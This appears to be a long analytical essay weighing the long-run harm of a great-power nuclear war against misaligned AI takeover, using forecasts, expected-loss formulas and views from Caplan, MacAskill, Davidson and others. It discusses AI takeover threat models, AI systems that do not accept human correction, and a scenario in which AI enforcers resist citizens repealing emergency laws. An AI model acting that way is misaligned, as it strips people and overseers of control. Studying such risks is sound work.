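Severe cooling and a strong victor are also unlikely to occur together. If smoke from burning cities darkens the sky for years, the attacker starves along with everyone else. If little soot reaches the stratosphere, far more people survive, but the risk of a permanent victor is somewhat higher, because the attacker might keep enough industry to dominate the survivors.

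### Ruling the countries that stayed out

Suppose one great power does win, with its government, part of its industry and several hundred warheads intact. It would still have to deal with the rest of the world, including any nuclear-armed countries that had not fought. It could threaten to destroy cities in countries without nuclear weapons, but such threats would be a poor way to run those cities' schools, courts and police.

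If direct rule took one soldier or police officer for every fifty inhabitants (an invented ratio), ruling two billion people would take 40 million. The victor would have lost many of its own young adults in the war, so it would have to recruit locally, as most empires have done, and local recruits can change sides.

Consent might be an easier route to world rule. The economist Bryan Caplan worries that fear of catastrophe will lead governments to accept surveillance and central control that could later be captured by a totalitarian movement, which would demand complete obedience in private as well as public life. After a nuclear war, the case for a world authority that could inspect every laboratory and missile base would be stronger than ever. Survivors might freely agree to one, with the victor supplying most of its money and troops.

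Readers of Caplan's argument disagreed about how dangerous a world government would be. One thought that a planned, democratic one would be safer than an empire that emerged by accident, partly because an aspiring dictator would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. Another replied that governments already ignore their constitutions and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. Both have a point, but an authority with real power over every army is dangerous if the wrong people capture it, whatever its constitution says.

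### Outliving the founders

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter on world dictatorship, Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes have been short-lived by nature or by luck (extracts published on Econlib, 2005). Hitler's regime fell because it lost a war. The Soviet and Chinese regimes softened because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less committed. The Soviet Union then killed far fewer of its own people, and China turned towards a market economy.

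Succession is therefore the main problem for a totalitarian state, and Caplan thinks foreign rivals make it harder to solve. To keep up with freer countries, the state has to let its future leaders learn about them, and some of those leaders lose faith in the system. A world government would have no rivals, so it could raise its leaders in isolation. One reader offered ancient Egypt as an example of a state that lasted thousands of years with little outside pressure.

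In a 2008 post for Econlib, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism over roughly the next century at less than 1 per cent, mainly because it gives a dictator who tries to rule permanently only a 5 per cent chance of success, even where the technology allows it. Neither estimate is specific to the aftermath of a nuclear war. A war would remove some rivals and strengthen the case for central control, but it would also destroy much of the technology that a permanent ruler would need.

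Without AGI, a victor would still face the obstacles that ended earlier regimes: the death of its leaders, mutiny, revolt and foreign rivals. Neutral countries could rearm, and the Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in only four years. These obstacles don't guarantee a quick end, since North Korea's ruling family has overcome them for more than 75 years, but a few generations is far from permanent.

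AGI could remove these obstacles. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AGI to imitate him closely. Stalin would never have died, and copies of him could have filled every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Nobody inside the state would have been left to soften the regime or start a coup. MacAskill adds that such a ruler might not need terror, because a government that can design the minds of new AI citizens, and perhaps of human children, can create a population that sincerely supports it.

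The danger therefore depends on how soon the victor gets AGI. If it had a 2 per cent chance of losing power each year until then, it would have an 82 per cent chance of still ruling if AGI came after 10 years, 36 per cent after 50 years, and less than 2 per cent after 200. The 2 per cent rate is invented, but it illustrates why a victor with working chip factories is more dangerous than one that has to rebuild from scratch.

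The same reasoning gives a rough size for the whole risk. If there were a 20 per cent chance that the war had a strong victor, a 20 per cent chance that this victor then gained control of the world, and a 20 per cent chance that its rule became permanent, the total would be

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

If a future under permanent tyranny is worth nothing, the risk of one adds less than 0.01 to the war's permanent-loss fraction. With a 50 per cent chance at each step, it would add 0.125, more than the 0.07 from the earlier illustration of lost industry. The higher probabilities would fit a short war in which one side already had AGI, or nearly had it, and used it to disarm the other. Much of that loss might not be due to the war, since a country with such a lead might have come to dominate the world in peacetime.

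### A human tyrant or a misaligned AI

If a human dictatorship became permanent, it might be as bad as a misaligned AI takeover, or worse. The researcher Tom Davidson compares the two in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a Forethought essay from early 2025. He considers a person or small group using AI to seize control of the world.

Davidson first compares average behaviour and finds current AI models more patient, honest and unselfish than most people. He thinks training explains the difference, because evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, whereas developers try to reward only good behaviour and can watch an AI much more closely than anyone can watch a child. But average behaviour isn't what matters here, because a typical person doesn't seize the world and a typical AI might not either.

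Rulers who take power by force are probably worse than average, so AI rulers could be worse than human ones even if AI systems have better values on average. Suppose that people's values have an average score of 0, where higher is better, and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1. AI systems average 1, but their standard deviation is 3 because nobody knows what they will care about. If scores follow a bell curve and only those who score below −2 would seize power, the average human ruler scores about −2.4 and the average AI ruler about −3.6.

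Davidson doubts that the real selection works this way. Whether an AI takes over may depend mostly on whether it accepts human correction, much less on how good its other aims are. Developers could fail to make an AI obedient and still succeed in making it kind. He also expects AI systems to care about things people can recognize as valuable. The people most willing to seize the world are more likely to be narcissists or psychopaths, and humans can be sadistic or vengeful, while an AI with strange goals would have no reason to be. Davidson also thinks an AI clever enough to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes, though a human ruler could get the same benefit by following AI advice.

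There are also good arguments for the human ruler. Nearly everyone values happiness, friendship and play, and a dictator with no enemies left and unlimited wealth has less to gain from cruelty. Davidson also accepts that later AI systems may spend most of their training on automated tasks that reward success instead of kindness. That could leave them with drives, such as finishing a project on time, that would produce little of value if the AIs ran the universe.

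In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover. One commenter on the forum LessWrong recalled that several people there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The disagreement is mostly about what goals a misaligned AI would have, and nobody has good evidence about that.

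The victor in a nuclear war may also differ from the usurper Davidson describes. It could be an elected government that was attacked first, with thousands of officials who grew up in a free country. Such a government might abuse its power, but the war would not have selected its leaders for sadism. A dictator who started the war to rule the world would be much closer to Davidson's case.

Human tyranny therefore matters to the comparison mainly because it could become permanent. Unless the tyrant gets AGI, people have a good chance of outlasting the regime. A misaligned AI would start with the advantages that a human ruler would have to build.

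### Building AGI too soon after a war

A war that nobody won could still do lasting harm by making people's values worse, even if the change would otherwise be temporary. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Denkenberger, who studies how to feed people after global catastrophes, pointed out that these worse values might shape the first AGI and so become permanent.

Imagine that twenty years after a nuclear war, the surviving industrial countries distrust one another and have got used to martial law and to the idea that some refugees must starve. One of them builds AGI and puts it in charge of the army, the police and the borders, with instructions to enforce the emergency laws. Thirty years later most citizens want those laws repealed, but the AI systems treat the attempt as a threat, as their makers instructed. The values of one bad period can then last as long as the AI does, because the new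 generation can't take over the police and the courts and change the rules, as it would have in an ordinary state.

How likely this is depends on whether values recover before AGI arrives. Suppose half the damage to people's values disappears every thirty years. This rate is invented. West Germany and Japan changed faster after 1945, but they had a lot of outside help.

| Time from the war to AGI | Damage to values that remains |
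|---|---|
| 10 years | 79% |
| 30 years | 50% |
| 100 years | 10% |
| 300 years | 0.1% |

A war that left some industry standing would be more dangerous in this respect than one that destroyed it everywhere. If rebuilding took thousands of years, the anger and fear from the war would fade long before anyone could build AGI, although the culture that built it might be better or worse than today's for other reasons.

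One way to lower the risk, which MacAskill suggests, is to make major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson proposed a 19-year limit for every law and constitution. More recently, Intelsat, an international project, built the first global network of communications satellites. Its member countries began with interim agreements and negotiated permanent ones several years later. A postwar government could put similar time limits on anything it asked AI to enforce, but it would have to do so while frightened, when governments are least inclined to limit their own powers.

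A war could also raise the chance of misaligned AI takeover. Beckstead thought the danger would be much greater if superintelligence were built by less capable scientists in a violent world, under an authoritarian government, than by highly capable ones in an open society. But a war might also destroy chip factories and data centres, delaying AGI by decades. Beckstead doubted in 2015 that extra time would help much, because it is hard to prepare for a technology that is decades away. That objection is weaker now that researchers have powerful AI systems to study, but it still applies if the war kills the researchers or destroys the computers they need.

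Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of a takeover is 10 per cent without a war and 15 per cent after one, and that a takeover destroys 95 per cent of the future's value. The extra risk adds about 0.05 to the war's permanent-loss fraction, compared with 0.07 from lost industry. If the delay instead lowered the chance of a takeover to 5 per cent, the fraction would fall by about 0.05.

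## Weighing the probability of each catastrophe against its permanence

The argument's last premise is that nuclear war is not so much more probable than misaligned AI takeover that the difference in probability makes up for the difference in permanence. Testing it takes two numbers for each catastrophe:

expected long-run loss = probability of the catastrophe × permanent-loss fraction

War is therefore the worse long-run risk only if

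P(war) ÷ P(takeover) > L(takeover) ÷ L(war)

where P is the probability and L is the permanent-loss fraction. (The formula treats a small chance of losing everything like the certain loss of a small part, which some philosophers reject.)

Here is an example in which all the inputs are invented. After a great-power nuclear war, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving. The survivors have a 97 per cent chance of rebuilding industry, and the rebuilt civilization's future is worth 95 per cent as much as the one that the war destroyed. If failure at either of the first two steps leaves a future worth nothing,

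L(war) = 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.088

The earlier illustrative figures for extinction (0.01), lost industry (0.07) and permanent tyranny (0.008) happen to add up to the same total, but the split is different.

Now suppose that the chance of such a war this century is 10 per cent, the chance of a takeover is 3 per cent, and a takeover destroys 0.9 of the future's value. The expected losses are

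war: 0.10 × 0.088 ≈ 0.009

takeover: 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.027

War is more than three times as likely as takeover, but the expected loss from takeover is about three times as large. The two expected losses would be equal if the probability of war rose to about 31 per cent, or if its permanent-loss fraction rose to about 0.27.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and holds the others fixed. The last column is the ratio of the expected loss from takeover to the expected loss from war, so war is worse wherever the ratio is below 1. In the original example, the ratio is 3.1.

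| Input | In the example | Range tried | Takeover loss ÷ war loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving a war | 99% | 90% to 99.9% | 1.6 to 3.4 |
| Chance of rebuilding | 97% | 80% to 99% | 1.1 to 3.9 |
| Value of the rebuilt future | 95% | 70% to 100% | 0.8 to 6.8 |
| Probability of war | 10% | 30% to 2% | 1.0 to 15 |
| Probability of takeover | 3% | 0.3% to 30% | 0.3 to 31 |
| Loss in a takeover | 0.9 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.7 to 3.4 |

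The probability of takeover matters most, because informed people disagree about it by a factor of roughly a hundred. The value of the rebuilt future is a less obvious input, but it matters next most. Lowering any of the three inputs about the aftermath of war by one percentage point reduces the expected value by nearly the same amount, between 0.009 and 0.010 of the future. But the evidence that people would survive is much better than the evidence about their values and governments a century later, so the estimate of the rebuilt future's value could be wrong by far more.

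Several small errors can also add up. If the chance of survival is 97 per cent, the chance of rebuilding 90 per cent and the value of the rebuilt future 85 per cent, the war's permanent-loss fraction is 0.26. The two catastrophes are then almost equal, although none of the three changes would have made them so by itself.

### Estimates for nuclear war

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) ran the largest survey of nuclear experts so far, reported in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. Between March and May 2024, they asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045. The median expert answered 5 per cent and the median superforecaster 1 per cent. In a shorter survey, the median member of the American public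 answered 10 per cent.

Ten million deaths is a low threshold for a great-power war. Even the war between India and Pakistan with a hundred small weapons would exceed it, killing about 27 million people directly. The respondents spread the risk fairly evenly over five conflicts, but only two of them, Russia against NATO and China against the United States, are between great powers. The experts' figure for a great-power nuclear war by 2045 may therefore be nearer 2 per cent. But they answered before New START expired, and they thought the risk could rise quickly. The median expert saw a 25 per cent chance that China would invade Taiwan by 2030, which would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance of violent conflict between Russia and NATO, which would triple it.

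The Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* reports forecasts from an older tournament, held in 2022, that used a higher death threshold. Participants estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median was 8 per cent among 13 nuclear experts and 4 per cent among 88 superforecasters.

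Those forecasters disagreed about which base rate to start from. Some counted no such catastrophes in 77 years, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki were far too small to qualify. Others started from the one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 1945. A few applied the "rule of three": if an event has not occurred in n years, its yearly probability is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 per cent confidence. After 77 years the limit is 3.9 per cent a year. A risk that high would make a catastrophe this century almost certain, so the record rules out very little. Forecasters who gave more weight to near misses, such as the Cuban missile crisis, tended to give higher estimates, but they had to guess how close each crisis had come to war.

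In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor*, Stephen Clare (writing as poppinfresh, 2022) estimated a 35 per cent chance of a serious direct war between great powers by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of one deadlier than the Second World War. Clare put the chance of an existential disaster from great-power war at 1 to 2 per cent. Almost all of that risk comes from weapons not yet invented, so the estimate is a poor guide to a war with today's arsenals. To estimate the chance of permanent rule by a victor, Clare multiplied a 1 per cent chance of a global totalitarian takeover after a war by a 1 per cent chance that it could never be undone. The result, 1 in 10,000, is an eightieth of the earlier illustrative figure of 0.008. Several academics disliked the model because it leaves out feedback between its parts, and Clare expected some of the numbers to change tenfold with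 more research.

Some alarming figures about war are shares of survey respondents, not probabilities. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 447 strategists and foresight specialists at the end of 2025. More than 40 per cent expected another world war within ten years, and 22 per cent expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons. If every respondent had put the chance of a world war at 45 per cent, none might have said they expected one, because each would have thought it less likely than not.

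### Estimates for AI takeover

In most surveys about AI, the questions are about mass deaths or a broad loss of human control, so the answers give only a rough estimate of the probability of a misaligned takeover.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports some of the newest estimates. In May and June 2026, a panel of AI experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The panel considered two scenarios. Under slow progress, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

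| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was roughly 30 per cent.

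These figures include misuse and accidents, after which people might still be in charge, but leave out takeovers that kill few people. They may also overlap with estimates for nuclear war, because a war started by a faulty AI warning system could count as an AI catastrophe. Some of the experts thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

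People who work on AI safety give much higher figures. In February 2026, 59 of those invited to a summit on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered every cause, and several respondents pointed out that disempowerment need not make the future bad. People who thought these risks were small would also have been less likely to attend. One critic guessed that the invited group represented perhaps 30 per cent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

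Estimates made before the latest AI systems came out differed just as much. In 2020, Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 10 from misaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12 per cent chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 2 per cent.

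Paul Christiano's 2023 estimates are unusual because they separate takeover from other ways AI could go wrong. He put the chance of AI takeover at 22 per cent, with 15 percentage points from AI systems that people build and 7 from smarter systems that those systems build. He also gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, so roughly half of that danger must come from something other than takeover, such as people misusing AI. He warned that his figures changed from day to day and should be treated as having "0.5 significant figures".

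### Yearly risks and century-long risks

A yearly probability looks tiny beside a probability for a whole century. Ruhl (2023), in *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, cites an average that Luisa Rodriguez calculated from several forecasts, which puts the chance of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.38 per cent a year. Next to a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, war seems 26 times less likely. But if the yearly risk p stays constant, the chance of at least one war in N years is

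1 − (1 − p)^N

Over the 74 years to 2100, this comes to about 25 per cent, which makes war two and a half times as likely as the AI catastrophe. After about 97 years, the probability of war passes 31 per cent, the level at which war matched the AI catastrophe in the first example.

People can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that a larger probability means a higher annual risk, even when it covers a longer period. Among the older surveys that Williams and colleagues list, one from 1997 gave a 29 per cent chance of nuclear war within fifty years, and one from 2005 gave a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten. The 1997 figure amounts to 0.7 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent for the 2005 figure.

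The yearly risk of nuclear war is very uncertain. Ruhl cites the engineer Martin Hellman's rough estimate of 1 per cent a year, with a range from 0.1 to 10 per cent. Over a century, the low end gives about a 10 per cent chance of war and the high end makes it practically certain.

A constant yearly risk is also a poor description of AI takeover. Christiano thought almost all of the danger would fall within ten years of building powerful AI. If so, comparing the two risks requires estimating how likely war is before AGI arrives, since a later war would involve very different weapons and perhaps very different governments.

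The median respondent at the 2026 summit gave AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2033. At 0.38 per cent a year, the chance of an American-Russian nuclear war by then is about 3 per cent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median member of the expert panel expected AGI much later. The median forecast was an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with 2050 as the most likely date if they did. At the same annual rate, the chance of war by 2050 is about 9 per cent.

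The panel's date may well be too late. In spring 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel's definition of AGI also covered only non-physical work, yet the summit's date was earlier even though its definition included physical jobs.

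War looks worse over a longer period. If the danger from AI passes within a few decades but the danger of nuclear war continues at 0.38 per cent a year, the chance of war reaches 53 per cent over two centuries. Someone who expects this should give war more weight than they would based on the figures for 2100.

### Extinction and the indirect effects of war

Vasco Grilo, who writes about global catastrophes, calculated in 2024 that nuclear war has a 5.93 in a trillion chance of causing human extinction in a given year between 2025 and 2050. The figure combines two estimates. One multiplies the yearly chance that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war (1.31 per cent), the chance that the world then produces too little food for everyone (4.22 per cent), and the chance that such a famine kills all humans (one in a million):

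0.0131 × 0.0422 × 0.000001 ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The other estimate, based on the death tolls of past wars, is 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. Grilo took the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product.

Readers criticized several parts of the calculation. The one-in-a-million figure comes from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years. One reader objected that this describes species in general, not a species during a famine. Taken literally, the figure would mean that running out of food doesn't make extinction any more likely. Grilo answered that humans are so much better supplied than most mammals that only a severe food shortage would put them in a comparable position.

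Another reader thought nobody could justify so low a number for something as complicated as nuclear war. Anyone who sees a 10 per cent chance that the real risk is above 1 in 100,000 can't have an overall estimate below 1 in a million, even if the risk is zero in all other cases. Grilo replied that an event isn't likely just because it is hard to model, since the human body is also complicated and yet nobody grows ten metres tall. The reader pointed out that people have measured billions of humans but have never seen a large nuclear war. The reader's objection seems right, because the evidence supports a very low chance of direct extinction but not one measured in trillionths.

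The most important reply came from a third reader and would hold even if Grilo's figure were correct. The reader agreed that direct extinction was very unlikely, but argued that most of the long-run risk from nuclear war is indirect. Besides the dangers from biological weapons and the loss of democracy, a war that ruined NATO countries and Russia could destroy their chip industry and leave China to dominate the development of AGI.

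The first example shows how little depends on extinction. If survival were certain, the war's permanent-loss fraction would still be

1 − 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.079

compared with 0.088 before. Ord's figures have a similar gap. Ord put the existential risk from nuclear war itself at 0.1 per cent over a century, but guessed that great-power war accounts for about a tenth of all existential risk, which he put at 1 in 6. That is about 1.7 per cent, or 17 times as much, because it includes the ways in which war makes other dangers worse.

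Grilo accepted that indirect effects could matter, but would not have been surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to AI lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. If the chance of war is 10 per cent, a war would then have less than a 1 in 10 million chance of causing lock-in. Even Clare's low estimate for a permanent victor is a thousand times higher. Nobody knows enough about postwar politics to be confident that the chance is as low as Grilo suggested.

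The indirect effects of war don't make it a greater danger than AI. The reader who stressed them still wanted far more effort to go into AI, because they are only part of the total risk, which also includes AI's much larger direct risk.

### Averaging estimates that differ enormously

In March 2022, shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying in a Russian nuclear attack on London within the next month. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), the highest estimate, 0.02 per cent, was four million times the lowest, 0.000000005 per cent.

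When estimates differ this much, the answer can depend on which average is used. The arithmetic mean of the highest and lowest figures is about 0.01 per cent, while their geometric mean is 0.00001 per cent, a thousand times lower. Grilo's result has the same weakness, since the arithmetic mean of its two underlying estimates would be 47 times higher than the published figure.

The choice of averaging method matters much less when the estimates are close together. Ruhl reports that Rodriguez's arithmetic mean for the probability of any nuclear war was 1.1 per cent a year. Ruhl used more estimates and a geometric mean of the odds, and got 0.99 per cent.

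Someone who thinks each forecaster is equally likely to be right should use the arithmetic mean, because expected loss has to include the cases in which the highest estimate is correct. But a single careless estimate can greatly change the mean. If nine people put a risk at 0.1 per cent and one puts it at 30 per cent, the mean is 3.1 per cent, and nearly all of it comes from one person. The median, which most surveys report, is 0.1 per cent and would be the same if the tenth person had said 90. It is best to find out why the tenth person disagrees, and to report both the mean and the median if that isn't possible.

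The same problem affects the permanent-loss fraction. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that the true fraction for war is 0.03 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.6. The most likely value is 0.03, but the correct figure for the formula is the average, 0.087.

The probability and the permanent-loss fraction also have to refer to the same event. Most wars that kill 10 million people would do far less lasting damage than a full exchange between the United States and Russia. Multiplying the probability of the smaller event by the permanent-loss fraction of the larger one exaggerates the risk.

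History can't settle these disagreements, partly because of what Ruhl calls an observer selection effect. If a nuclear war had wiped out civilization in 1962, nobody would be compiling statistics about it, so any civilization that looks back at its past will find that it was lucky. Ruhl doesn't think this is a strong objection to the estimates, because most nuclear wars would leave people alive to count them.

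### AI risk after a nuclear war

A civilization that rebuilt after a nuclear war could still lose everything to an AI takeover later. The war's permanent-loss fraction should include only the part of that risk that the war adds.

To count only that part, let t₁ be the chance of a takeover without a war and t₂ the chance after one. If a takeover destroys 0.9 of the future and the other inputs stay as in the first example, the war's permanent-loss fraction is

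L(war) = 1 − 0.912 × (1 − 0.9t₂) ÷ (1 − 0.9t₁)

where 0.912 is the product of the three original inputs. If the war doesn't change the chance of a takeover, the two brackets cancel and the result is still 0.088. With the earlier illustration's rise from 10 to 15 per cent, the fraction is 0.13, and with a fall to 5 per cent it is only 0.04.

In work on great-power war, Clare expected the dangerous period after a war to last about a century, which seemed short. A reader replied that a great deal could happen in that century, including the development of AGI by a society that was still badly shaken. Clare then recognized a hidden assumption that such decisive events would not happen until civilization had recovered.

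A high chance of takeover also reduces what there is to lose in a war. Suppose takeover has a 50 per cent chance of happening whether or not there is a war. The future is then worth only 0.55 of what it would be without that danger, and a war destroys 0.088 of this reduced value, or about 0.048 of the original. The chance of war reduces what there is to lose in a takeover much less, because a 10 per cent chance of a war that destroys 0.088 lowers the value of the future by less than 1 per cent. People who are very worried about AI therefore have a further reason to rank takeover above war, even if they also worry about war.

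### Putting the published estimates together

The next table combines the permanent-loss fractions from the first example (0.088 for war and 0.9 for takeover) with published probabilities for the period to 2100. Christiano's figure has no end date, but he expected almost all of the risk to come soon after people build powerful AI.

| Source of the probabilities | War | AI | Expected loss from war | Expected loss from AI |
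|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 4% | 2.1% | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Nuclear and AI experts, 2022 | 8% | 12% | 0.007 | 0.11 |
| Rodriguez's average; AI experts in 2026, slow progress | 25% | 2% | 0.022 | 0.018 |
| Rodriguez's average; AI experts in 2026, rapid progress | 25% | 10% | 0.022 | 0.09 |
| Rodriguez's average; Christiano, 2023 | 25% | 22% | 0.022 | 0.20 |

War comes out worse only in the third row, and only slightly. That row combines a fairly high estimate for war with the experts' estimate for slow AI progress, a scenario that looks less and less like the world of 2026.

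All the AI figures except Christiano's are for catastrophes with mass deaths, and some of those would not be takeovers. Suppose only half were takeovers, the rest did no permanent damage, and takeovers with few deaths were too rare to matter. The expected losses from AI in the first four rows would then fall by half, but the third row would still be the only one where war was worse.

War would be worse than AI even under rapid AI progress if war's permanent-loss fraction were 0.27. The expected loss from war in the fourth row would then be 0.066, compared with 0.045 for AI after the same halving. But this result requires the combination of a 25 per cent chance of war, lasting damage three times as great as in the first example, and a fairly low share of takeovers among AI catastrophes.

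## Whether permanence should decide the comparison

The expected-loss formula measures each catastrophe by the share of the long future it would destroy. Using the formula therefore assumes the argument's third premise, that most of what is at stake lies in the long future.

### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom drew the most demanding conclusion from this premise. In a 2003 paper he argued that utilitarians who add up everyone's welfare and aren't averse to risk should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later proposed that anyone who wants to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He called this rule Maxipok and described it as a rule of thumb at best.

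Applying Maxipok strictly makes AI takeover look even worse compared with war. In the earlier example, people have a 96 per cent chance of surviving a nuclear war and rebuilding industry, and the rebuilt future is worth 95 per cent as much as the old one. Under Maxipok, only the 4 per cent chance of failure matters, because a future that is 5 per cent worse is still OK. But a takeover that destroys 90 per cent of the future's value counts as a complete failure.

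In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that Maxipok makes sense only if almost all likely futures are either very good or nearly worthless, and nobody can bring about one in between. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Their counterexample is a world in which terrorists with biological weapons have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make the future permanently 5 per cent worse. Under Maxipok, people should create the government, even though this would lower the expected value of the future from 0.99 to 0.95.

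They split the effect of any action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people avoid one, with 0 for the situation without the action and 1 for the situation with it. The change in expected value is

(P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

Maxipok takes account of the first term only. For the nuclear war in the example, the two terms are

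(0.96 − 1) × 1 + 0.96 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.040 − 0.048 = −0.088

On the graded view, more than half of the long-run loss from the war comes from futures in which people recover but end up somewhat worse off. With a 10 per cent chance of war and a 3 per cent chance of takeover, the expected loss from takeover is 7.5 times that from war under Bostrom's rule, and 3.1 times on the graded view. If the rebuilt future were worth 85 per cent instead of 95, the graded ratio would fall to about 1.5, while the ratio under Bostrom's rule would not change.

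### Futures in between

MacAskill and Assadi consider several defences of Dichotomy, including the claim that any reasonably good civilization will eventually become nearly ideal. If that were true, a society that had rebuilt after a war would become nearly ideal too, and the 5 per cent loss would disappear. They reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might deliberately avoid hearing the arguments.

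Another defence is that value levels off as futures get better. If a hundred billion people could live freely and happily on a restored Earth or beyond it, hardly anyone would swap that future for a 0.1 per cent chance of something even better and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. If such a future is already close to the best, many histories could lead to it, including some that include a nuclear war. But the badness of suffering doesn't seem to level off, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems roughly ten times as bad. Bad futures would then differ enormously in value, and a rule that treats them all as equally failed would miss most of what matters about them.

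The last defence is that the best use of matter and energy might be a thousand times better than most others. Nearly every future that missed it would then be almost worthless. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this. They point out that even if it is true, different groups might divide up space, and the total value would depend on how much went to the groups that used it best.

That argument also applies to AI takeover. If AI systems left people a fifth of the reachable stars, and people used them well, the loss would be closer to 0.8 than to 1, where 1 is a total loss. Treating losses as a matter of degree therefore gives more weight to a war that people recover from and can give less weight to a takeover.

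One reader thought MacAskill and Assadi had attacked too strong a version of Bostrom's idea. The reader suggested that most permanent changes for the worse would destroy more than 90 per cent of the future's value, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. On this view, a war might leave about one rebuilt world in twenty with almost no value, but would seldom make every rebuilt world 5 per cent worse. The expected loss is about the same either way, and if the reader is right, Maxipok would give nearly the same ranking as the graded view.

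One could also defend a focus on catastrophe by claiming that nothing short of extinction has a lasting effect. MacAskill and Assadi point out that on this view only the survival of the civilization that humans started would matter, and an AI that killed everybody would continue that civilization. Anyone who holds this view therefore can't also call AI takeover the worse risk on the grounds that it is permanent. MacAskill and Assadi reject the view because they think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

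They would replace Bostrom's rule with a focus on "grand challenges", where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. Nuclear war easily qualifies, because with the figures in the example, lowering its probability from 10 to 8.8 per cent would be enough to meet that threshold.

### Ethics without the long future

Some people reject premise 3. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for somebody. If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so they lose nothing. The difference between a war that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone, which Parfit thought was very large, is then only the last 80 million deaths.

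This view still gives the future some weight. Many people who hold it think it is bad to create someone whose life is miserable, so an AI takeover that led to generations of suffering would still count heavily, as would a war whose survivors raised children in famine. But the view does not count the loss of good lives that nobody will ever live, which makes up most of the loss in the case against takeover.

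Others accept that future lives matter but give them less weight the further away they are. If the weight falls by 3 per cent a year and every year is otherwise equally valuable, an infinite future is worth only about 34 years at today's weight. At 0.1 per cent a year, it is worth about a thousand years, a tiny part of the billion years Parfit had in mind.

Governments have good reasons to discount future money, because they can invest it now and because people may be richer later. Those reasons don't make a death in the year 2500 less bad. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, one death today would outweigh 2.6 million deaths in 500 years, which is very hard to believe. It is reasonable to discount for the chance that future people never exist, but that requires an estimate of extinction risk rather than an interest rate.

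Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, avoid the dispute by leaving the long future out. They argue that the American government should spend much more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters even if future generations don't matter at all. They count only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates for the next hundred years (10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for a full-scale nuclear war), they get a combined risk of

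1 − 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95 ≈ 0.17

or about 1.85 per cent per decade. An American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years would be about 1 per cent, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

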